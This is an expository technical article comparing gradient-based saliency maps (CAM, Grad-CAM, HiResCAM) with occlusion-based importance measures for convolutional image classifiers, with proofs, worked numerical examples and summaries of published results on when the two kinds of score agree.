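# Agreement between gradient-based and occlusion-based importance measures for image classifiers

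## The two ways of scoring image regions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "car wheel". An importance measure gives each region of the picture a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to a class's score under some stated definition. Engineers use these measures to find out whether a dog classifier depends on the dog or on the lawn behind it. In medicine, people's trust in the program can depend on the same check. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek et al., 2025), for example, uses a prostate cancer detector whose users want to see that it responds to the tissue patterns a pathologist would use.

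The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts saliency methods into two families. Gradient-based methods use derivatives from inside the network. Occlusion-based methods change part of the image and measure how the output changes. Both produce a coloured map laid over the image. The two maps estimate the same quantity under some conditions, but often they do not, because the methods work differently.

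### From pixels to a class score

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The input is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, or channel, and each filter produces one. A step called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. Many layers also pool, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

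*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters and, after pooling, leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. The fifth and last convolutional layer leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6. Maps in the second layer respond to corners and colour edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The last layer therefore has a very coarse grid, but each position in it carries a good deal of meaning. A cell is one position in that grid, taken across all channels.

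Older networks passed the last grid through several fully connected layers, in which every value has its own weight to every output. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, because fully connected layers tend to overfit, while an average has no parameters to fit. In that first version the network made one feature map per class and averaged each map into a class score. The more usual ending today, as *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) describes it, averages the maps and then applies one linear layer, a weight matrix plus a bias. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, $w^c_k$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias, the score is

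$$y^c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

This raw score is the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1.

For example, suppose a toy network has two 2 × 2 feature maps. The first responds to wheels and holds 4 and 2 in the top row and 0 in both bottom cells. The second responds to foliage and holds 0 in both top cells and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. For the class "car", the maps' weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is 0. The maps average 1.5 and 1, so the logit is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.

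### Slopes and removals

A derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when one number changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the full set of these derivatives, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient with respect to the pixels to make one of the first maps of this kind. They justified it as a linear approximation that holds near the given image.

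Removal is a large change, and it can fall well outside the neighbourhood where the gradient is accurate. Suppose a logit depends on one activation $a$ through $y = \min(a, 1)$. At $a = 3$ the slope is zero, so a gradient method would give the activation zero importance, yet setting it to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0. The *Saliency Maps* chapter describes this as the saturation problem. Gradient methods can also overestimate the effect of removal. If $y = \max(0, a - 2)$ and $a = 3$, the slope is 1, so slope times activation predicts a fall of 3, but the real fall is 1.

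For a straight line such as $y = 2a$, slope times activation and removal both give 6 at $a = 3$. The pooling and linear layer at the end of the network above are also linear in this way, so the two kinds of score can coincide at the last convolutional layer.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network had found the object in a picture or was exploiting the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the network again at each position, and plotted the output against the position of the square. In general form, for a region $R$ and a fill value $v$,

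$$O_R = y^c(x) - y^c(x_{R \to v})$$

where $x$ is the image and $x_{R \to v}$ is the same image with the pixels of $R$ replaced by $v$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their occlusion maps by this subtraction. A positive score means that the logit fell when the region disappeared, so the region supported the class. A negative score means that the logit rose, perhaps because the region held evidence for something else.

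When Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face in one picture with the square, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The size of an activation can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a class score.

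Occlusion leaves the user several choices. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, objects that nothing in the method requires a grey square rather than a blur, or a square rather than a circle, and the choice of fill value does change the scores. The size of the square also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, judging by how the maps looked.

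### CAM and Grad-CAM

The class activation map, or CAM, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Their step is to swap the order of the two sums in the formula for the logit. The weights then act cell by cell, before the averaging:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the CAM. In the toy network its values are 8 and 4 in the top cells and −1 and −3 in the bottom cells, and their average is the logit, 2. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, reporting that the bias has little or no effect on accuracy. Neither choice changes how the cells rank.

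CAM needs a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer. To get one, Zhou and colleagues cut the top layers off three well-known networks, added a new ending and trained them further on 1.3 million images. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They also found that the networks located objects better when the last grid was finer, so they made their cuts where the grid was still 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. The last grid of the unmodified GoogLeNet, one of the three, is 7 by 7.

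Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju and colleagues replace the weight $w^c_k$, which many networks do not have, with an average slope, which any differentiable network has:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the logit of the chosen class.
2. Run backward from that logit to the same layer, which gives a slope for every cell of every map.
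3. Average the slopes over each map to get one weight per map, $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In a network with global average pooling, every slope in map $k$ equals $w^c_k / Z$, so Grad-CAM, before it removes negative values, equals CAM divided by the number of cells, $Z$. For the toy network, this gives 2, 1, −0.25 and −0.75. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging in step 3 and multiplies each activation by its own slope before summing over channels. Researchers usually date the original methods by their published versions, which are from 2014 for occlusion, 2016 for CAM and 2017 for Grad-CAM.

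Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they think these probably belong to other objects. Without this step, their error at locating the main object on a standard test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But when the goal is to measure a region's contribution, dropping these cells loses information, since occlusion scores can be negative too. Krebs and colleagues preferred CAM to another variant, GradCAM++, partly because CAM's maps kept the negative regions, as occlusion maps do.

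Before a user sees the map, software scales it to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the cells. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes this treatment as standard. Scaling turns the toy map into 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and it would do the same to a map of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0 from an image with far weaker evidence. The picture therefore shows where the evidence lies relative to the rest of the same image, but not how much evidence there was. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to a 224 by 224 image adds no information, because all 50,176 pixels are computed from the same 49 numbers.

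### What each one costs

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. Occlusion takes one forward pass for every position of the patch. For an image $L$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and a step of $s$ pixels, occlusion needs $((L-p)/s + 1)^2$ passes. A 32-pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image needs 169 passes, and a step of 8 pixels raises this to 625. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ranks occlusion as the slowest of the three methods it timed and describes fine-grained occlusion maps as impractical. But it also notes that occlusion is the easiest to implement and works on any network, including one without usable gradients.

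Krebs and colleagues timed the methods on one tissue slide, cut into 1,499 tiles, with a single graphics card.

| Method | Time per tile | Time per slide | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 0.99 min | 1,084 MB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.20 min | 1,578 MB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.87 min | 36,308 MB |

Switching from occlusion to their own implementation of HiResCAM cut the time for all 87 slides in their test set from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The gap widens for larger images because, with a fixed patch size, the number of occlusion passes grows with the square of the image's side, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) notes for classifiers of gigapixel slides. Its comparison allows occlusion 50 passes at every image size, which keeps the amount of computation steady but makes the patches coarser as images grow.

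These costs explain much of the interest in agreement. If a cheap map reliably matched the expensive one, nobody would need the expensive one.

### Logit or probability

Occlusion and gradient methods can track either the logit or the probability, and the choice alone can make two maps differ. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class. CAM decomposes the logit. The softmax links the two:

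$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and both logits are 5, so each class has a probability of 0.5. Covering the cat lowers the cat's logit to 1 and doesn't change the dog's. For the class "dog", the occlusion score is then 0 in logits but about −0.48 in probability, because the dog's probability has risen to 0.98. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they synthesised images typical of a class because a class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall.

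Probabilities also flatten out. If the dog's logit is 20, its only rival's is 0, and covering the dog's face halves the dog's logit to 10, the probability falls by less than 0.0001. Gradients suffer in the same way. Cai proves that a Grad-CAM map for the probability, before negative values go, is a mixture of logit maps,

$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \,(E^c - E^k)$$

where $E^k$ is the logit map for class $k$. Subtracting the other classes' maps has a benefit: in Cai's example the logit map for "tiger cat" also lit up a boxer dog in the picture, and the probability map did not. But every term carries the factor $p^k$ of a rival class, so the whole map fades when the network is nearly certain. On a picture of an axolotl that the network classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability map failed to mark the animal and the logit map succeeded.

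Using the logit also has a weakness, because two networks that give identical probabilities can have different logit-based heatmaps. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^t$, so the probabilities don't change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by making $t$ depend on the activations in one corner of the last grid. The altered network classifies exactly as before, but its logit-based heatmaps are badly distorted.

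Researchers have not settled whether to use logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes one view that the logits are the real output and the probabilities a convenient way to display it, and another that the logits are only an intermediate step, which is consistent with training usually scoring the probabilities. Benchmarks have not settled the question either. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-type methods tended to do better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better on logits.

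The logit is the natural choice for comparing occlusion with CAM, because the last layer computes it by simple addition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also take it as the default in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If a study measures occlusion in probabilities and CAM in logits, its result cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the scale.

### Comparing two maps

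Occlusion scores and CAM values can differ in scale, so studies often compare only the order in which they put the regions. Spearman's rank correlation does this. It replaces each score by its rank, takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each region, and computes, for $n$ regions without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Here are the four cells of the toy network again, with invented scores for covering the matching quarter of the image:

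| Region | CAM | Rank | Occlusion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Top right | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | −3 | 4 | −0.4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. This correlation is high, yet the two measures disagree about which region matters most. Post-processing can also change the correlation, even when the network and image stay the same. Setting the negative CAM values to zero ties the bottom two cells for third place, and the correlation, which must be computed directly from the ranks when there are ties, drops to 0.74.

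Whether the measures agree on a single image thus depends on both how they rank its regions and how large their scores are. Attribution methods in general often disagree even on the ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Bau points out that an occlusion map describes one image and supports no general conclusion about the classifier. To learn how a car classifier uses wheels, one has to combine many maps, usually by averaging the scores of similar-looking regions. It is far from obvious that one can tell from this average how many of the images contain a wheel, or in how many the classifier's answer depended on it.

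## When the two scores are equal at the last convolutional layer

CAM and occlusion agree exactly on every image when the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and occlusion is applied to the last feature grid instead of the pixels. Setting a cell's activations to zero in every channel and recomputing the pooling and the linear layer lowers the logit by that cell's CAM value divided by the number of cells.

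### The proof

As before, the logit is the bias $b_c$ plus the average of the CAM values $M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$ over the $Z$ cells. Choose one cell, $(p,q)$, and set $A^k_{pq} = 0$ for every channel $k$. The CAM value $M^c_{pq}$ becomes zero, because every product in its sum now contains a zero. The other CAM values do not change, because $M^c_{ij}$ uses only the activations at cell $(i,j)$. The divisor $Z$ also stays the same, since the zeroed cell still counts in the average. Subtracting the new logit from the old one leaves a single term:

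$$y^c - y^c_{(p,q)\to 0} = \frac{M^c_{pq}}{Z}$$

The bias $b_c$ is in both logits, so it cancels. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero when they introduced CAM, but Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this was unnecessary, because a constant has no gradient and never enters the map. The bias does affect the total, since the falls for all the cells add up to $y^c - b_c$, the part of the logit that depends on the image. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, adds the bias to every cell's score so that the scores average to the logit. This shifts all cells equally and does not change their order.

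By the same argument, zeroing a set of cells lowers the logit by the sum of their CAM values divided by $Z$, so the cells' effects add without interacting. Overwriting a cell with some other fixed set of channel values, whose own CAM value is $m$, lowers the logit by $(M^c_{pq} - m)/Z$. Every cell's score then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Because the equality holds for each class separately, a user who has the CAMs of all classes can compute the new probabilities after any such removal without running the network again.

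Grad-CAM needs no conversion. Its channel weights already contain the factor $1/Z$, so its values, before the ReLU, are the falls in the logit.

### A worked example

As an example, a 2 × 2 grid has two channels, whose weights for the class are 2 and −1, and the bias is zero. Row by row from the top left, channel one's activations are 3, 1, 0, 0 and channel two's are 1, 0, 2, 0. The first cell's CAM value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the other three are 2, −2 and 0. The four values average 1.25, which is the logit. The table splits the logit into parts, each a weight times an activation divided by four.

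| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel one | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel two | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Cell total | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

Zeroing the top-left cell leaves channel one with an average of 0.25 and channel two with an average of 0.5, so the logit falls by 1.25 to 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. This fall is the cell's CAM value, 5, divided by 4. It equals the whole logit only because the contributions of the other three cells cancel. Zeroing the bottom-left cell instead raises the logit to 1.75, a fall of −0.5, which is also that cell's CAM value divided by 4.

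The last row of the table is also the Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU. The ReLU changes −0.5 to 0, so the map becomes 1.25, 0.5, 0, 0. A viewer can no longer distinguish the bottom-left cell, which has evidence against the class, from the bottom-right cell, which has no evidence for or against it. The remaining scores add up to 1.75, more than the logit. The tie also lowers the rank correlation with the zeroing scores from 1 to 0.95, although the two sets of scores were identical before the ReLU.

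Many common networks end this way, and Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer once software has scaled the maps.

### A linear layer without pooling

Some networks skip the pooling and feed the whole grid to the final linear layer, which then has a separate weight for each channel at each cell. Suppose such a network has one channel and two cells, with activations 2 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias. The logit is 6 − 2 = 4. Zeroing the first cell lowers the logit by 6, and zeroing the second raises it by 2, which is a drop of −2.

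The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. The gradients here are 3 and −1, and both activations are 2. HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by its activation and gives (6, −2), which is correct. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to get a single weight of 1, and gives (2, 2). The second cell counts against the class, but Grad-CAM gives it the same score as the first. Both maps sum to 4, so checking that a map sums to the logit would not reveal the error.

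No choice of channel weight would fix this. With one channel, a method that uses one weight per channel can only rescale the feature map or flip its sign, so locations with equal activations always get equal scores. Almost every method in the CAM family uses one weight per channel. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, wrote Grad-CAM and its main successors in a common notation and found that HiResCAM was the exception.

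Draelos and Carin prove the general case. Flatten the last feature maps into one long vector $A$, so that the logit is $y^c = w^c \cdot A + b_c$. The gradient of the logit with respect to $A$ is the weight vector $w^c$. Multiplying it by $A$, element by element, gives exactly the products that the network adds up to compute the score. HiResCAM sums these products over the channels at each cell:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}$$

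Each activation appears in only one product, so zeroing a cell subtracts exactly $H^c_{ij}$ from the logit. In the special case of average pooling, all the weights of channel $k$ equal $w^c_k/Z$, and HiResCAM equals CAM divided by $Z$. Draelos and Carin compare HiResCAM to interpreting a linear regression, where a coefficient times its input is that input's contribution to one prediction.

Draelos and Carin's guarantee requires that the map come from the last convolutional layer and that exactly one fully connected layer follow it. For a network with several fully connected layers, or for a map from an earlier layer, there is no proof for either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin recommend that people in sensitive fields choose a network that meets the conditions and then use CAM or HiResCAM. This advice is about what to build, so it is not much use to someone who has to explain an existing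 network that doesn't meet the conditions.

### How far Grad-CAM strays in trained networks

A two-cell example shows that the averaging can mislead, but not how much this matters in practice. Draelos and Carin tested this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and ended each with a new convolutional layer of 512 feature maps and a new fully connected layer. They left out average pooling because the two methods would have produced the same maps with it. They trained the networks further on 7,087 images, using only whole-image labels, and tested them on 1,449 others.

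For each method they computed the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, between the map and the locations that the network used. HiResCAM necessarily scored 0 for every class, because it displays the products of weights and activations that define the locations used in these networks. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and the network, and averaged over the classes it was 1.31 for the ResNet and 1.19 for the DenseNet. The distances have no natural unit, so they are better for comparing classes than for judging how badly a viewer would be misled.

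Draelos and Carin also asked people to compare the maps. They randomly chose 250 image-class pairs and showed the ResNet's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, without naming the methods. Five crowd workers per pair said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object named in the label. In total, 42 workers gave 3,750 answers. The table shows the distances and the answers on size for six of the classes. The last two columns leave out workers who judged the highlights to be the same size.

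| Class | Distance, DenseNet | Distance, ResNet | Grad-CAM bigger | HiResCAM bigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 | 63% | 14% |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 | 57% | 29% |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 | 71% | 14% |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 | 52% | 36% |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 | 67% | 27% |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 22% | 68% |

Workers more often picked Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one in 16 of the 20 classes, and as the smoother or rounder one in all 20. The percentages for single classes are rough because each is based on about a dozen images on average. Size and distance are not closely related. The sofa maps had the smallest distance of any class for the ResNet, yet two thirds of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight the bigger one.

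Grad-CAM's maps tend to cover too large an area because it averages each channel's weights over all cells. A channel may be active over a whole animal but have a large weight in the final layer at only a few cells. Grad-CAM applies the average weight wherever the channel is active, including cells where the final layer's weight is close to zero.

In 18 classes the workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the named object. Draelos and Carin argue that this is not a point in its favour, because a classifier may recognise boats by the water around them, and a correct map of that classifier should then highlight the water. They make the same objection to a popular test that scores a map by how well it overlaps the object's outline. Grad-CAM did better on that test too, with a mean overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet. Their objection is convincing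 for these networks, because the algebra gives each cell's contribution without reference to where the object is. Grad-CAM may still be the better starting point for a program that outlines objects.

In the last part of the paper, Draelos and Carin applied HiResCAM and Grad-CAM to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, using a dataset of 36,316 scans with labels for 83 findings. In their examples, the network was predicting lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound prediction or wrongly conclude that the network was faulty. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

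### Max pooling

HiResCAM's exactness depends on the final steps being linear. Global max pooling, which replaces each feature map with its largest value, is not linear. For example, if one channel with a weight of 1 has activations of 5 and 4.9 in two cells, the logit is 5. A tiny change to an activation affects the logit only in the first cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0, and gradient times activation gives (5, 0). But zeroing the first cell lowers the logit by only 0.1, because the second cell's activation becomes the maximum. Zeroing the second cell changes nothing, and zeroing both lowers the logit by 5.

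With global max pooling, one channel and a positive weight $w$, gradient times activation gives the cell with the largest activation a score of $w$ times that activation. Zeroing that cell lowers the class score by $w$ times the difference between the largest and second-largest activations. The two importance scores are equal only when the channel is zero everywhere else. An object that covers several cells will usually produce a second activation close to the largest, so the scores probably differ most for large objects.

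The two scores put the cells in the same order in the example, but adding a second channel can make the orders opposite. Suppose that channel has a weight of 1 and activations of 0 and 3. Gradient times activation is now 5 for the first cell and 3 for the second, while zeroing lowers the logit by 0.1 for the first and 3 for the second. Neither score is wrong, because gradient times activation describes how the network arrived at this logit, and zeroing describes what the logit would have been without the cell. The two scores are equal when the last steps are linear. Max pooling is also used in practice, for example in the prostate cancer network that Krebs and colleagues studied.

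Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, prove that in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs and max pooling, the sum of each activation times its gradient at any layer equals the logit, apart from a term that comes from the biases of the later layers. In the max-pooling example, the sum is 5 + 0 = 5, which matches the logit. The theorem does not constrain how the logit changes when a single cell is removed, since the removal can switch the maximum to another cell or turn a ReLU off.

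Fu and colleagues used 1,000 images to test five networks and found that the bias term was small on average in the last spatial layers. Their variant of Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, weights each channel by an average of its gradients that gives strongly active cells more weight. On VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers, the XGrad-CAM map's total differed from the logit by 5.1% on average, compared with 30.3% for Grad-CAM. The 5.1% also applies to HiResCAM, because its total is algebraically the same as XGrad-CAM's. Within each channel, though, XGrad-CAM distributes credit in proportion to activation, and it gives (2, 2) in the unpooled example above, as Grad-CAM does.

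### Zeroing whole channels

Several methods fall between gradient-based and occlusion-based measures. They keep CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but get the weights by removing something and rerunning the network. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) removes a channel by setting its feature map to zero at every cell, then computes the channel's weight from the drop in the class score. This still works where gradients vanish. The supplement includes photographs of two objects for which the class output has saturated. In these, Grad-CAM's map spills over onto the wrong object, while Ablation-CAM's does not.

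In a network with average pooling, zeroing a channel and zeroing a cell are two ways of slicing the same table. The worked example has channel falls of 2 and −0.75 in its last column and cell falls in its last row. To get from a channel's fall back to its CAM weight, one has to divide by the right quantity, and here the sources differ. Fu and colleagues prove that Ablation-CAM coincides with CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM under average pooling, but they divide the fall by the channel's summed activation. In a footnote they remark that the original paper roughly divides by the class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also give the original weight as the fall divided by the class score:

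$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{k \to 0}}{y^c}$$

Under average pooling with no bias, removing channel $k$ lowers the class score $y^c$ by $w^c_k \bar{A}^k$, where $\bar{A}^k$ is the channel's average activation. Dividing this fall by the summed activation, $Z\bar{A}^k$, gives $w^c_k/Z$, which is Grad-CAM's weight. Dividing it by the class score instead gives $w^c_k \bar{A}^k / y^c$. Since $y^c$ is the same for all channels, it only rescales the map when it is positive, but $\bar{A}^k$ differs between channels and gives extra weight to those active over a large area. In the worked example, dividing by the class score gives weights of 1.6 and −0.6 and a map of 4.2, 1.6, −1.2, 0 instead of 5, 2, −2, 0.

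Ablation-CAM can rank cells differently from CAM even in the linear case if it keeps its original denominator, the logit. For example, suppose two channels both have weight 1, with activations 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 3, 3, 3, and the logit is computed by average pooling. The CAM values are 4, 3, 3 and 3. Zeroing the first cell lowers the logit by 1, and zeroing any other cell lowers it by 0.75, so occlusion gives the same order as CAM. Zeroing the first channel lowers the logit by 1, and zeroing the second lowers it by 2.25. Ablation-CAM divides these falls by the logit, 3.25, to get the channel weights. The resulting map is about 1.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.1, which ranks the most important cell last. With Fu and colleagues' denominator, Ablation-CAM does reduce to CAM in the linear case.

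The published results fit this. Desai and Ramaswamy compared the methods by keeping only the pixels each map ranked highest and measuring how much the class score fell. A smaller drop suggests a better map. They expected near-identical results on ResNet-50, which has average pooling. With the top 20% of pixels, the average drop was 19.96% for Ablation-CAM and 21.41% for Grad-CAM. But Ablation-CAM did better on 46.78% of the images and Grad-CAM on 36.05%, so the maps differed on most images. On AlexNet, which has several fully connected layers, the average drops were further apart, at 58.48% for Ablation-CAM and 66.07% for Grad-CAM.

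Even outside the linear case, when Ablation-CAM uses the summed activation, each channel's contribution to the map adds up to exactly the drop in score caused by zeroing that channel. Fu and colleagues accordingly measured an error of 0 for it on VGG-16, against 0.030 for Grad-CAM and 0.008 for XGrad-CAM. Like HiResCAM's zero distance, this result follows from the definition. The error also measures agreement only by channel, not by location, because the method spreads each channel's drop over the positions where the channel was active. In the unpooled example, zeroing the only channel lowers the score by 4, the summed activation is 4, and the map is again (2, 2).

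Ablation-CAM needs one forward pass per channel. On VGG-16, Fu and colleagues timed it at 0.735 seconds per image, 35 times as long as Grad-CAM's 0.021 seconds.

### Masking the image with a channel

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also avoid gradients, but they remove parts of the image. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, rescale it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and multiply the image by it, pixel by pixel. What the channel responded to stays visible and the rest fades out. The network scores each masked image, and the channel's weight comes from that score:

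$$S_k = f^c(X \circ H_k) - f^c(X_b), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $H_k$ the mask made from channel $k$, and $X_b$ a baseline image. The map is the sum of the original feature maps with these weights. The baseline does not affect the result, because it shifts every $S_k$ by the same amount, which cancels in the second formula.

Score-CAM does not reduce to CAM either. The exponentials make every weight positive, and activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that this makes the final ReLU, which Score-CAM inherits from Grad-CAM, redundant. In the worked example, channel two has a weight of −1 but would still add to the map wherever it was active. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether $f^c$ is a probability or a logit. Two probabilities differ by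 at most 1, so one channel can outweigh another by a factor of at most 2.7. A difference of 5 between two logits gives a factor of 148, and a few channels may then dominate the map.

The Score-CAM paper's case against gradients includes a comparison of three channels on one photograph. Grad-CAM gave them weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but masking the image with the first channel raised the class score least. This shows that the gradient weight and the masking score measure different things. It is weaker evidence that the gradient weight is wrong, because a channel's contribution to the logit depends on how strongly the channel responded as well as on its weight, and rescaling every mask to run from 0 to 1 removes the information about response strength.

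In a test of VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, hiding half of each image's pixels according to the map lowered the class score by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The score rose on 30.6% of the images for Score-CAM and 19.6% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's advantage is sizeable, but the test measures the class score after multiplying the image by a map, which is also how Score-CAM sets its weights. The test therefore favours masking-based methods over gradient-based ones, regardless of which better describes the computation in the last layers.

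Some recent work treats agreement between the two kinds of map as a sign that a highlight is real. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) cleans up a Grad-CAM map, blends it with a Score-CAM map, and compares the blend with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. The fused map leans towards the higher value where the two are close and towards the average where they differ. But the blend contains the Score-CAM map, and both original maps are weighted sums of the same feature maps, so part of the agreement comes from how the maps are built.

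## Why zeroing regions of the image gives a different score

Zeroing a cell in the last convolutional layer requires rerunning only the pooling and the linear layer, so CAM can predict the result exactly. Occlusion usually puts the fill value into the pixels, so every layer has to run again. This changes cells both inside and outside the blanked region, and the change passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the logit.

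### Cells outside the region change too

In a convolutional network, the area of the image that each position depends on grows from layer to layer. With 3 × 3 filters, a position depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three, and each pooling step doubles the width that later layers add. On a 224-pixel image with a 7 × 7 grid, a heatmap draws each cell over a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but in a deep network the cell depends on a much larger area. Blanking a square therefore alters the neighbouring cells too, and the cell drawn over it usually keeps some activation because it also depends on the surrounding pixels.

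For a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the effect can be written out exactly. Let $P$ be the cells that the heatmap draws over the region $R$, let $M_{ij}$ be the CAM values for the full image, and let $M'_{ij}$ be the CAM values after the blanking. The occlusion score is then

$$O_R = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{P} M_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{P} M'_{ij} \;+\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{not } P}\left(M_{ij} - M'_{ij}\right)$$

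The first term is the region's CAM score. The second subtracts the score that the covered cells still have after blanking, and the third adds the change in the other cells' scores. CAM and occlusion give the same number only if these two corrections sum to zero.

The corrections can be large even in a linear network. Suppose an image is a strip of three regions with values 0, 3 and 0, with the object in the middle. The last layer has one channel with three cells, and each cell adds up its own region and the regions next to it, so all three cells hold 3. With a class weight of 1, the logit is their average, 3, and CAM gives each cell a score of 1. Zeroing the middle region sets all three cells to 0 and lowers the logit by 3, while zeroing either end changes nothing, so the occlusion scores are 0, 3 and 0. Both sets of scores add up to the logit, but CAM assigns two thirds of it to the empty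 end regions.

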